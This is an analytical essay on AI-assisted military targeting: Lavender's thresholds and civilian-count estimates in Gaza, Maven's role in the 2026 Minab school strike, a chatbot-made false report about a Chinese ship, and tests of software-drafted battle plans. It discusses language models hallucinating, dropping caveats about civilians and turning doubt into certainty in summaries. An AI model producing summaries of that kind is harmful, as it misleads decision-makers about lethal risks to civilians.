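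For alleged junior militants, the sources said, the officer who handled a name after that only had to check whether the target was a man. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone meant that the software had probably made a mistake. This check took almost no time and caught some errors. But if a militant had given his phone to his son or older brother, the new user would pass it. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

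The army reportedly adopted this procedure about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found 90 per cent of them correct. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 wrong names. The true number could well be higher. B. said that the size of the list depended on where the army set the threshold. A lower threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, so an error rate measured at one threshold can't be assumed to hold at another.

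The 90 per cent figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. They checked affiliation with Hamas, and a source who had worked with the data scientists said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff used an equally broad definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The war may also have made the ratings less accurate, because some traits that are rare in peacetime, such as changing address often, are common in a displaced population.

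In the pilot example, the threshold came from weighing a missed warning against a false one. B. described a threshold that changed with the demand for targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". An officer who sees only the name cannot tell whether the threshold was lowered that day.

B. nevertheless defended the method in part, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His argument is serious because grief and anger can distort an analyst's judgement without leaving a trace in the file. To test it, the army would have needed to compare Lavender's error rate with that of analysts who judged the same people, and the sources mention no such comparison.

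### Counting civilians by area

An officer who accepts the target still has to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. In October 2023, the military showed journalists an office in Beer Sheva where large screens displayed a map of Gaza divided into 620 sections. According to Human Rights Watch, the colour of each section showed how many of its residents had evacuated, and labels marked hospitals, mosques and shelters. The system tracked more than a million mobile phones. Officers said the military used the map to help decide what actions it could take in each area and which weapons to use.

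A figure for a particular building takes a further step, which Just Security describes. Officers compare phone and Wi-Fi use in a sector with its pre-war level and treat the result as the share of residents still there. They then assume that people left each building at the same rate as they left the sector:

expected people in a building = pre-war residents × (phone activity now / phone activity before the war)

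If half the sector's population seemed to have left, a building that had housed ten people counted as holding five. According to Just Security, the military typically did not watch the house itself to see how many people were inside.

Both the pre-war population figure and the phone activity figure in the formula can be wrong. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data on all 620 blocks that the military had put online, apparently by mistake, in the source code of its evacuation website. The data included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not establish for certain what the military used the data for, but if these were the pre-war figures in the formula, the estimate for a block that had grown since the census would start too low. Phone activity also falls when people cannot charge their phones or the masts are down, and Israel had cut Gaza's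 power lines. The formula then counts people who stayed but have no working phone as having left.

Methods of counting civilians probably varied. The NZ Herald reports that software counted civilians in an area using image recognition on drone footage as well as smartphone signals. B. said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people" in each house, because they could not tell whether the residents were at home.

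### A block where the average is right

This method can fail even with perfect data. In a hypothetical block of 100 houses, ten people lived in each house before the war. Phone activity is now at 20 per cent of its old level, which is accurate because 200 of the 1,000 residents are still there. The formula puts two people in every house, but most houses are empty, and several families have moved together into the five that seem safest.

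| Number of houses | People actually in each | Estimate for each |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 |

The total and the average are correct, and a map colour meaning "four-fifths evacuated" would be too, but 160 of the 200 people are in houses where the estimate is 30 too low.

One might expect the errors to cancel out over many strikes, since the formula also puts two people in each of the 75 empty houses. They would cancel out if the military picked houses at random. But suppose it strikes when a signal shows that a wanted man is at home. If the signal is right, it never strikes an empty house. It is also more likely to find him in a crowded house than in a quiet one, simply because most of the remaining people are in the crowded ones. If he is as likely as anyone else to be in any of the 200 places, the number of people to expect in his house, including him, is:

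(160 × 32 + 40 × 2) / 200 = 26

The officer's screen would show an estimate of two civilians. A wanted man may avoid crowded houses, which would lower the number of civilians around him, or he may stay with his extended family, which would not. In either case, the estimate is an average for the area, and once a signal indicates that he is home, the officer needs to know how many civilians are in that particular house.

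Bad data would add to this problem. If half the phones still in the block have no power, the same reading of 20 per cent means about 400 people are there.

### Limits on expected deaths

The estimate matters because the military compared it with a limit on civilian deaths. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked. B. said the limit dropped to five after a week, which made it hard to attack when the whole family was at home, and then rose again. The sources said that for some senior commanders the army authorised the deaths of more than 100 civilians.

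*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, traced the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. The order let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets even if a strike put up to 20 civilians at risk. According to Firstpost, which summarised the investigation, the military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could put at risk each day. From November 2023 it tightened the rules, including by halving the number of civilians officers could put at risk in a strike on a low-level target.

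These figures were high by earlier standards. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said in an article carried by the NZ Herald that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. An American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said the US figure for a low-level commander was typically zero.

In the invented block, an officer could approve a strike on a house with 32 people in it under a limit of 20, ten, or even the five that B. found so restrictive, because the estimate is two. A military that tightens the limit without improving the estimate does not make the people in the five crowded houses any safer.

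The Israeli military acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be. It says that officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive in relation to the military advantage. If so, when an estimate is too low, the decision goes to a more junior officer, who then weighs too small a number against the military advantage.

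But missing information cannot explain every death. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about their film, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe an officer who knew of hundreds of cases in which families were at home. He was aware of a man talking to his wife, a television and a crying baby, and then he cleared the strike. They conclude that the military killed civilians intentionally, which the military denies. If this officer's account is true, a better display would not have saved those families, because he already knew they were there. Saving them would have required changing the policy on how many civilians he was allowed to kill.

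### How far the evidence goes

The evidence is strongest for the map of 620 sections, which officers showed to journalists and which resembles the data that Human Rights Watch found. The claim that officers used area figures for single houses is less certain but still well supported. According to Firstpost's summary, The New York Times reported that the military often relied on a "crude statistical model" based mainly on phone use. This fits Just Security's description, although the two accounts may draw on some of the same interviews. The difference between the estimates and the number of people actually in each building is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing the estimate for each strike with the number of people found afterwards.

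*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites Airwars, a London-based monitor, which counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count is evidence from outside the military that very deadly strikes were common. It cannot show whether the officers who approved the strikes expected so many deaths or had been given an estimate of only two.

The military and the officers agree that Lavender exists but disagree about almost everything else. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a statement in which the military calls it "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The military also denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The military told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently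 verify that each target is legitimate under military directives and international law. It said that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each attack individually and does not strike when that harm would be excessive.

The denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, in which the speaker described ranking people and setting a threshold. The denial may depend on the military using "identify" to mean a final decision that someone is a lawful target. That would not settle how officers treated the list in practice, for which the evidence is testimony. Four of the six sources gave the figure of 37,000, but some other details come from only one person. The 90 per cent accuracy figure is the sources' report of an internal check that no outsider has audited.

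*NAZA*, which premiered in September 2026, adds witnesses but is not an independent check on the earlier investigations, because Abraham also wrote many of them. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film-makers did not ask the military for a response before publication and that the 24 interviewees speak about different subjects, so they do not all corroborate one another. The most widely quoted claim, that commanders approved a strike on one man with 500 expected civilian deaths, is also the weakest. It comes from a single interviewee. The military denies ever planning or approving anything close to such a strike and says that intelligence staff often saw only a preliminary estimate, which they could mistake for the final decision. The film-makers answer that their sources included people who took part in final authorisations and that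 they checked the testimony against classified documents.

### Did approvals take seconds?

B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, the best-known figure from the Lavender investigation, and called himself "a stamp of approval". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who ran the West Point comparison, think the claim that officers approved strikes within seconds is likely incorrect, and cite reporting by the Washington Post. The claim also contradicts the military's statement that an analyst independently examines targets.

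B.'s account is narrower than the claim later based on it. The 20 seconds covered the check that a junior target was a man, after which permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". Somebody also had to find the house and choose a weapon, so the whole process must have taken longer than 20 seconds even if B. was accurate. His account of his own routine cannot establish what was typical, because other officers, or the same officers later in the war, may have looked at each name for much longer.

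A longer total time would not answer the criticism either, because several people could spend an hour between the alert and the strike working on the house, the weapon and the civilian estimate without any of them asking whether the man was a fighter. The military could release records of how long analysts kept open the raw intelligence on each person. These records could not prove that anyone had read it carefully, but they would show how often nobody had opened it.

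## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. According to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), the strike killed 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. US targeting data still listed the building as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of the country's armed forces.

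The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the Pentagon had still not published its report, so most public information about the decision comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, based on interviews with officials directly involved in the investigation. They described an accumulation of small failures and said there were limits on what they could share. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* credits much the same findings to Bloomberg News, so the two articles probably rest on the same interviews and do not confirm each other.

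### An entry that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US intelligence had identified the whole site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images show that, apparently by 2017, walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site operated openly as a school.

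In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets, so the analyst's remarks never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier reporting on the investigation, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

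That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Outdated entries were a problem well before the war with Iran. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

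The analyst's remarks, like the list of clinics in the warehouse example, were somewhere targeting staff would not see them. Staff could therefore miss them without any algorithm ranking them low or wording them weakly. Anyone who opened the target entry would have seen the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, with no sign that a colleague had noticed a change.

The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and the playground was visible from space. It should therefore have shown a school, provided it was sharp enough. Perhaps nobody checked it for that, or perhaps someone saw the football pitch and trusted the label anyway, much as the crew of the Vincennes kept believing that the airliner was a fighter. In either case, newer imagery would have helped only if someone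 had examined it more carefully.

### What Maven does with the data

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The current system collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other material, and combines them into a single picture of the battlefield, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that it has more than 150 data inputs.

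Commanders can use Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank them by strategic importance. From late 2024 it included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to support this work. Maven identifies the friendly unit in the best position to strike a target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the weapon. After a strike it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. It therefore helps with three of the four stages in the division of automation, which are acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision.

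Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems to do this. Replacing them with one helps because an officer searching nine systems can easily miss the one that matters, and the analyst's remarks got lost for that sort of reason.

A system can combine data without checking them. One source may label a building as a naval facility while another supplies an image of it with children's games painted on the ground. Software can put the label and the image on the same map, but it won't compare them unless someone has built a function to do so. Palantir reportedly added one after the strike. A combined display can also make it harder to see how old each piece of data is. If it shows no dates, a building that analysts checked last week can look the same as one they last checked ten years ago.

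The school reached the target list because of its old label. Planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had the Revolutionary Guard's navy high on its list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The mistake was already in the data, so Maven does not seem to have discovered the site or mistaken a school for a base. If the ranking relied on the recorded type of facility, the error also moved the site up the list. With a correct entry, the building would have belonged on the no-strike list.

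### The pace of the first day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Planners had prepared the first day's list in advance, so these figures show the pace of the strikes but not the total time people spent on each target. The 20 seconds in the Lavender investigation does not show that total either.

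The officials said that in past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how well they fitted the aims of an operation, but that before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this work in several minutes. Separately, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise the targets.

Matching targets to aims faster does not necessarily mean checking them less. The building was labelled as a naval headquarters, which fits the aim of crippling a navy, so an officer could have spent three hours matching the two without learning that the building was a school. The staff could have spent the hours they saved on verification, but according to the officials, the short deadline created urgency instead. Slower work by hand might have given someone more chances to notice something odd in the entry, but there is no evidence that it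 would have in this case.

In the officials' account, people approved the target and Maven helped them prepare it. This is consistent with what Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March, that AI tools sift data "so our leaders can cut through the noise and make smarter decisions". But what counts as noise depends on what someone is looking for, and a remark about a new wall and a painted playground could easily seem irrelevant to a planner searching for naval bases.

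The launch crew could not correct the mistake because they fired the cruise missile from far away and, unlike the gunship crew over Kunduz, did not have the target on their sensors. The best chance to notice the playground was therefore during planning, when someone could still compare a recent image with the entry.

### Who did not review the site

In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after the military misidentified its target. The Biden administration then built up teams in the Pentagon to reduce civilian harm. Their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, assessing whether civilians were present, and developing less dangerous ways to attack.

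Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that he cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The annual report of the Pentagon's centre for the protection of civilians is consistent with this.

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such a review was not mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Hiring more people would address only the cuts.

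A rough calculation shows how the cuts could affect target review in a campaign of this size. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per target, a figure invented for illustration, one person would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to check 1,000 targets. Ten people would need about 17 hours each, or two to three days. A sensible team would start with the riskiest sites, but a single person could have checked only a small part of the list in the time available, and might not have picked a building listed in the database as a naval facility.

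It is unclear whether a full team would have caught the error. If its members had started from the same entry, they might have accepted it too. But they would have been looking for civilians rather than confirming that a target fit the plan, and anyone could buy pictures that showed signs of a school.

Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, might have been another safeguard. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. The earlier objection that agencies could not vet every target is weaker here, because the US chose when to start the war.

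Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting posts. Hegseth's cuts therefore added to an existing shortage of specialists.

### Automation bias, a database fault or a staffing decision?

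The officials said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on potential targets. It is not clear why they expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

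Palantir and the officials could both be right. Maven may have done everything the contract required while its users took the lack of a warning to mean that the data were sound. The pilot who overrated the software's hit rate made the same mistake with an empty map, but Maven may not have been checking for outdated entries at all.

If the officials are right about these expectations, some staff relied on Maven more than its design warranted, which is a form of automation bias called an omission error. Whether this explains the missed school depends on what evidence they could have reached. The analyst's remarks were in a separate tool, so watching Maven more carefully would not have revealed them, and the database was at fault for that gap. But someone could have asked for a recent satellite image, and automation bias may explain why nobody did, or why nobody looked closely at the one they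 had.

Lack of time could explain why an officer would leave the picture unopened equally as well as trust in the software, and both may apply to the same officer. Interviews some months later are a weak way to tell the two causes apart. Records of what staff opened would be better evidence, as with the approvals in Gaza.

If the analyst's tool had been connected to the database, targeting staff would have had about seven years to notice the remarks and correct the entry. The correction still would not have been certain, because someone would have had to act on the remarks, and reviews of the building had already ended without an update.

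Without Maven, the database would still have contained the wrong entry. Staff would have compiled the target list by hand, from the same data and under the same political pressure. They would probably have listed fewer targets for the first day, so the school might have been left off. But the site might well have been included anyway, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority.

If a full civilian-harm team had helped plan the strike, at least one person would have had the job of asking who used the building. More time might also have helped, if staff had used it to check.

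All three explanations therefore seem to apply. The database fault put the error on the list. The staffing cuts, the decision to leave the remaining civilian-harm staff out of the planning and the short deadline removed chances to catch it. Automation bias may explain why some people did not compensate for the missing checks, because they thought the software was already doing them. The evidence for automation bias is the weakest, since it consists of unnamed officials' statements about what "some" staff expected.

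Officials at first gave a different explanation. Klare quotes a New York Times report of 11 March in which they said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". That fits how the error began, because people had failed to update the data. But "human error" suggests that someone was careless, when the analyst had usefully recorded the changes in 2019 and the system of databases failed to make use of that work. The phrase also leaves out the decisions about staffing and deadlines. The later account may be biased too, because officials who opposed Hegseth's cuts would have had a reason to emphasise them, and readers cannot tell who was speaking.

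### The UN finding on verification

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its findings on the strike. The same report accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), so the mission is unlikely to have favored Tehran.

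The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The school was clearly identifiable as civilian, and the mission found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the building was a military target. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission considered this more than negligence and concluded that the US had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

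"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also had to work without American cooperation. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The lack of cooperation affects findings about what American officers knew more than findings about the condition of the building, which satellite images and witnesses can establish.

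The finding of recklessness may be compatible with the officials' account. If the analyst's remarks never reached the planners, they may not have known of any particular reason to doubt the entry. But a command that knows its target data are often years old, and strikes 1,000 sites without checking them, can expect some entries to be wrong even if it doesn't know which. Lawyers would have to decide whether that awareness is enough for recklessness in law, but it would be odd if poor record-keeping gave a military a better excuse.

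According to The Straits Times, the mission also says in its report that the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. In the officials' account, the building was on the list because of its old classification. Both could be true. But if planners had current information about a commander in the building, they were paying attention to it shortly before the strike, and the outdated database explains less of the error. The error would then resemble relying on the phone alerts in Gaza, from which officers learned that a wanted man was at home but not who was with him.

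Amnesty International had reached a similar conclusion in March. It attributed the attack to the United States and found that US forces had not taken all feasible precautions to spare civilians.

### The death toll and the unpublished report

Counts of the dead still differ. The figures in the ABC Color article add up to 156, which WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives as a minimum, citing an investigation by Drop Site News. Shalev reports an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women’s Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims*, from late November, still gives an official Iranian total of 168 dead and at least 95 wounded. In May, Klare gave a figure of more than 170. The counts of 156 and 157 deserve more confidence because they are easier to check. Both include the number of children, and one also includes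 the number of staff and parents. Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. The officials describe two Tomahawks, one of which may have landed in the grounds, while the Iranian newspaper refers to three separate strikes.

The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. According to the Los Angeles Times, some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the missiles were American. In May, Cooper told members of Congress that the inquiry had linked the damage to a US strike. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, and on 14 July he told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

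The officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon says it is still under way. In October, The Straits Times reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The elections passed without a release. A provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not start as long as the Pentagon could maintain that the investigation was unfinished.

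## Language models that summarise intelligence and draft options

The wrong entry for the Minab school had been in a database for years. During the same war, an American analyst using AI produced a new false report, and US forces prepared to act on it. The report, which circulated across the US military in the spring, warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

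The analyst had used a chatbot, which runs on a language model. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Militaries can use them to summarise intelligence, and Maven has included one since late 2024. Other software drafts plans of attack for a commander to choose from.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

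CNN reported, citing anonymous sources, that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's manifest (its list of cargo) into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Four of the sources described the preparations to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Officials found the error when they examined the report more closely, shortly before the operation was due to begin.

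CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that it is also unclear how the analyst used the AI and how the error was discovered. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, there is no information on what checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the boarding. Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

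Retellings of CNN's story differ on how the chatbot got its material. In Ynetnews' version, the system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot that mixture. The difference matters because if the analyst supplied everything, he or she could have checked the answer against it. If the system fetched some of the material, the answer may have depended on evidence the analyst never saw.

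Keating thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. Whether it is depends on whether the analyst had access to evidence against the chatbot's answer. The manifest might have been such evidence, though weak, since smugglers would be unlikely to declare nuclear parts. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, but it is hard to say how much of the error was the analyst's without knowing what was on their screen.

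The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A guess about a ship's cargo looks like a chatbot's answer when it appears in a chat window, but in the standard format it looks like finished intelligence, which decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They have some reason to, because a trained person has normally weighed the sources behind a finished report. Here the format may have led decision-makers to assume checks that nobody had made.

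Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their information is, or even to ask where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data come from.

People caught the mistake, which counts in favour of human review. However, boarding a Chinese ship could have led to an armed confrontation between two nuclear powers, so officials had an unusually strong reason to read the report again. They have much less reason to recheck the thousandth building on a target list. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere, but such accounts can't include errors that nobody caught. US officials said there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information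 before using it in operations.

Even a very low error rate could put false statements in many intelligence reports. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI tools, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Most of those prompts were probably about office work. But if only one prompt in 100,000 led to a false statement in an intelligence report, 20 million prompts would lead to 200 false statements.

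### How a summary differs from a filtered list

A filtered list omits some material but leaves the rest unchanged. An officer who opens an item on the list finds the analyst's own words, probably with a date and a source. A generated summary replaces the originals with new sentences, so it can mislead by what it says as well as by what it omits.

The best-known problem is hallucination, in which the model writes something that is in none of its sources. The invented text is as fluent as the rest, so the officer cannot identify it just by reading. The chatbot's claim about the ship's cargo may have been a hallucination or a bad inference from real data.

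A model can also drop a qualification such as "possible" or "on one occasion", or turn doubt into certainty by writing "shows" where the analyst wrote "is consistent with". When it merges two reports into one sentence, it can lose their sources, so the officer can't tell which half came from a camera and which from a paid informant. Two reports that go back to the same informant can then look like independent confirmation.

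Human summarisers make all these mistakes too, but a commander can ask a staff officer why a sentence is missing, and the officer may remember. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it may be plausible without being the real reason. These models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can produce a careful summary of a report on one run and a careless one on the next.

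### One report in two versions

Suppose an analyst writes this about a repair workshop:

> At 02:10 on Tuesday, clear drone video showed two lorries unloading long crates. A contact who has been right about half the time so far says the crates held rocket motors. Washing was hanging on the upper-floor balcony on Monday, so families may be present. The upper floor has not been visible since.

One summary might read:

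> Two lorries delivered crates to the workshop early on Tuesday. A contact of mixed reliability says the crates held rocket motors. Families may be present on the upper floor, but none have been observed since Monday.

Another might read:

> Two lorries delivered rocket motors to the workshop early on Tuesday, according to drone video and a human source.

The second version is shorter and easier to read, but it omits the families. It also makes a claim by a contact who is wrong half the time sound as if a drone had filmed it, when the video showed only crates. A reviewer who checked the summary only for invented facts might well pass it, because the lorries, the motors, the video and the contact are all in the original.

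The first version gives an officer a reason to ask for another look at the upper floor. With only the second, whoever prepares the collateral damage estimate may assume that a workshop is empty at night. A well-built model could also make this omission. If someone had asked for a summary of what the enemy was storing, washing on a balcony would have seemed irrelevant, like the children in the warehouse yard.

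An officer can treat a summary that doesn't mention families much as the pilot treated the empty map. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 reports mention possible families, and software drops one in ten of those mentions each time it summarises. Staff condense intelligence several times before it reaches the commander. If software did the condensing each time, about 54 of the 200 mentions would be gone after three rounds.

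| Number of summaries in a row | Remarks lost, out of 200 | Share of final texts without a remark whose original report had one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 38 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 54 | 6.3% |

These figures are invented, on the assumption that every remark is equally likely to be kept. Hesitant remarks may be dropped more often than firm ones, so most of the losses could occur when nobody is sure who is in the building. The table also leaves out families that no analyst noticed.

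The same example can also be used to argue for the software. After three summaries, 146 of the 200 remarks still reach the commander. The officer in the warehouse example had time for only the top ten of forty observations. A model processes all forty, so even with some errors and omissions, its summary may protect more people than an accurate list that nobody finishes.

Which of these is better depends on how often the model drops such remarks. An armed force could measure that by planting remarks about civilians in test reports and counting how many reach the final text. It would need to give human staff the same reports for comparison, and to count changes of wording as well as omissions. If "possible families present" becomes "no confirmed civilian presence", the remark is still in the text, but the commander will take it to mean the opposite.

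### Plans drafted by software

A course of action is a detailed plan for reaching an objective. It might specify which aircraft should attack which targets, with which weapons and by which route. When software drafts several courses of action, the operator chooses among options that the system has already selected. An essay in War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap".

The US Air Force has tested such software in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Human-machine teaming means people and automated systems sharing a task, and the study of how well they do it. The second experiment, DASH 2, took place in Las Vegas in August 2025. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, it lasted two weeks and brought together serving personnel, companies and developers. The organisers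 included a research unit that specialises in human performance.

Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports results from a speech by Major General Robert Claude. Human staff and AI tools had to find ways of striking a set of targets with an assigned mix of aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The headline figure of 400 times faster compares the time per plan, about 320 seconds for the staff and 0.8 seconds for the tools. General Claude added that the AI tools' plans were not necessarily all viable.

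The Department of Defense was more enthusiastic, reporting that the software was about as accurate as the human staff after only two weeks of development. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's measured tone with that of the Air Force's press release a few days earlier. Both accounts can be true. Human plans also fail, so software that is as accurate as people but writes many more plans will also write many more bad ones.

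The software did far better in the next experiment, DASH 3. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, gave the results in the US Air Force's *human machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. AI systems took less than a minute, and the best reached 97 per cent.

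| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, time | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2, quality | – | About as accurate as people |
| DASH 3, time | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3, viable plans | 48% | 97% for the best |

If the DASH 3 figures are reliable, they strongly support using the software. Suppose each plan succeeds or fails independently. A staff that offers three plans, each with a 48 per cent chance of being viable, would then have no viable plan about 14 per cent of the time. With ten plans at 97 per cent, this would almost never happen. Some of the ten would often share a fault, because the same software wrote them from the same data, but the advantage would still be large. A commander who gets a sound plan within a minute could spend the other 18 minutes checking the target.

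The comparison favours the machine because it sets the best software against human performance in general. A fairer test would compare the best of each, or the average of each. The Air Force also both ran the experiment and announced the results. How much weight the percentages deserve depends on who judged the plans and whether they knew which a machine had written. An officer who helped to develop a tool, or who distrusts it, could easily judge a borderline plan differently from an outsider.

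Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast to other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Subtle errors are more worrying than obvious ones because staff will reject a plan that sends an aircraft further than its fuel allows, but may approve one with a less obvious fault. Finding such faults takes time, and the software can produce plans much faster than anyone can read them. In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, one person would need more than 100 hours to review one company's output.

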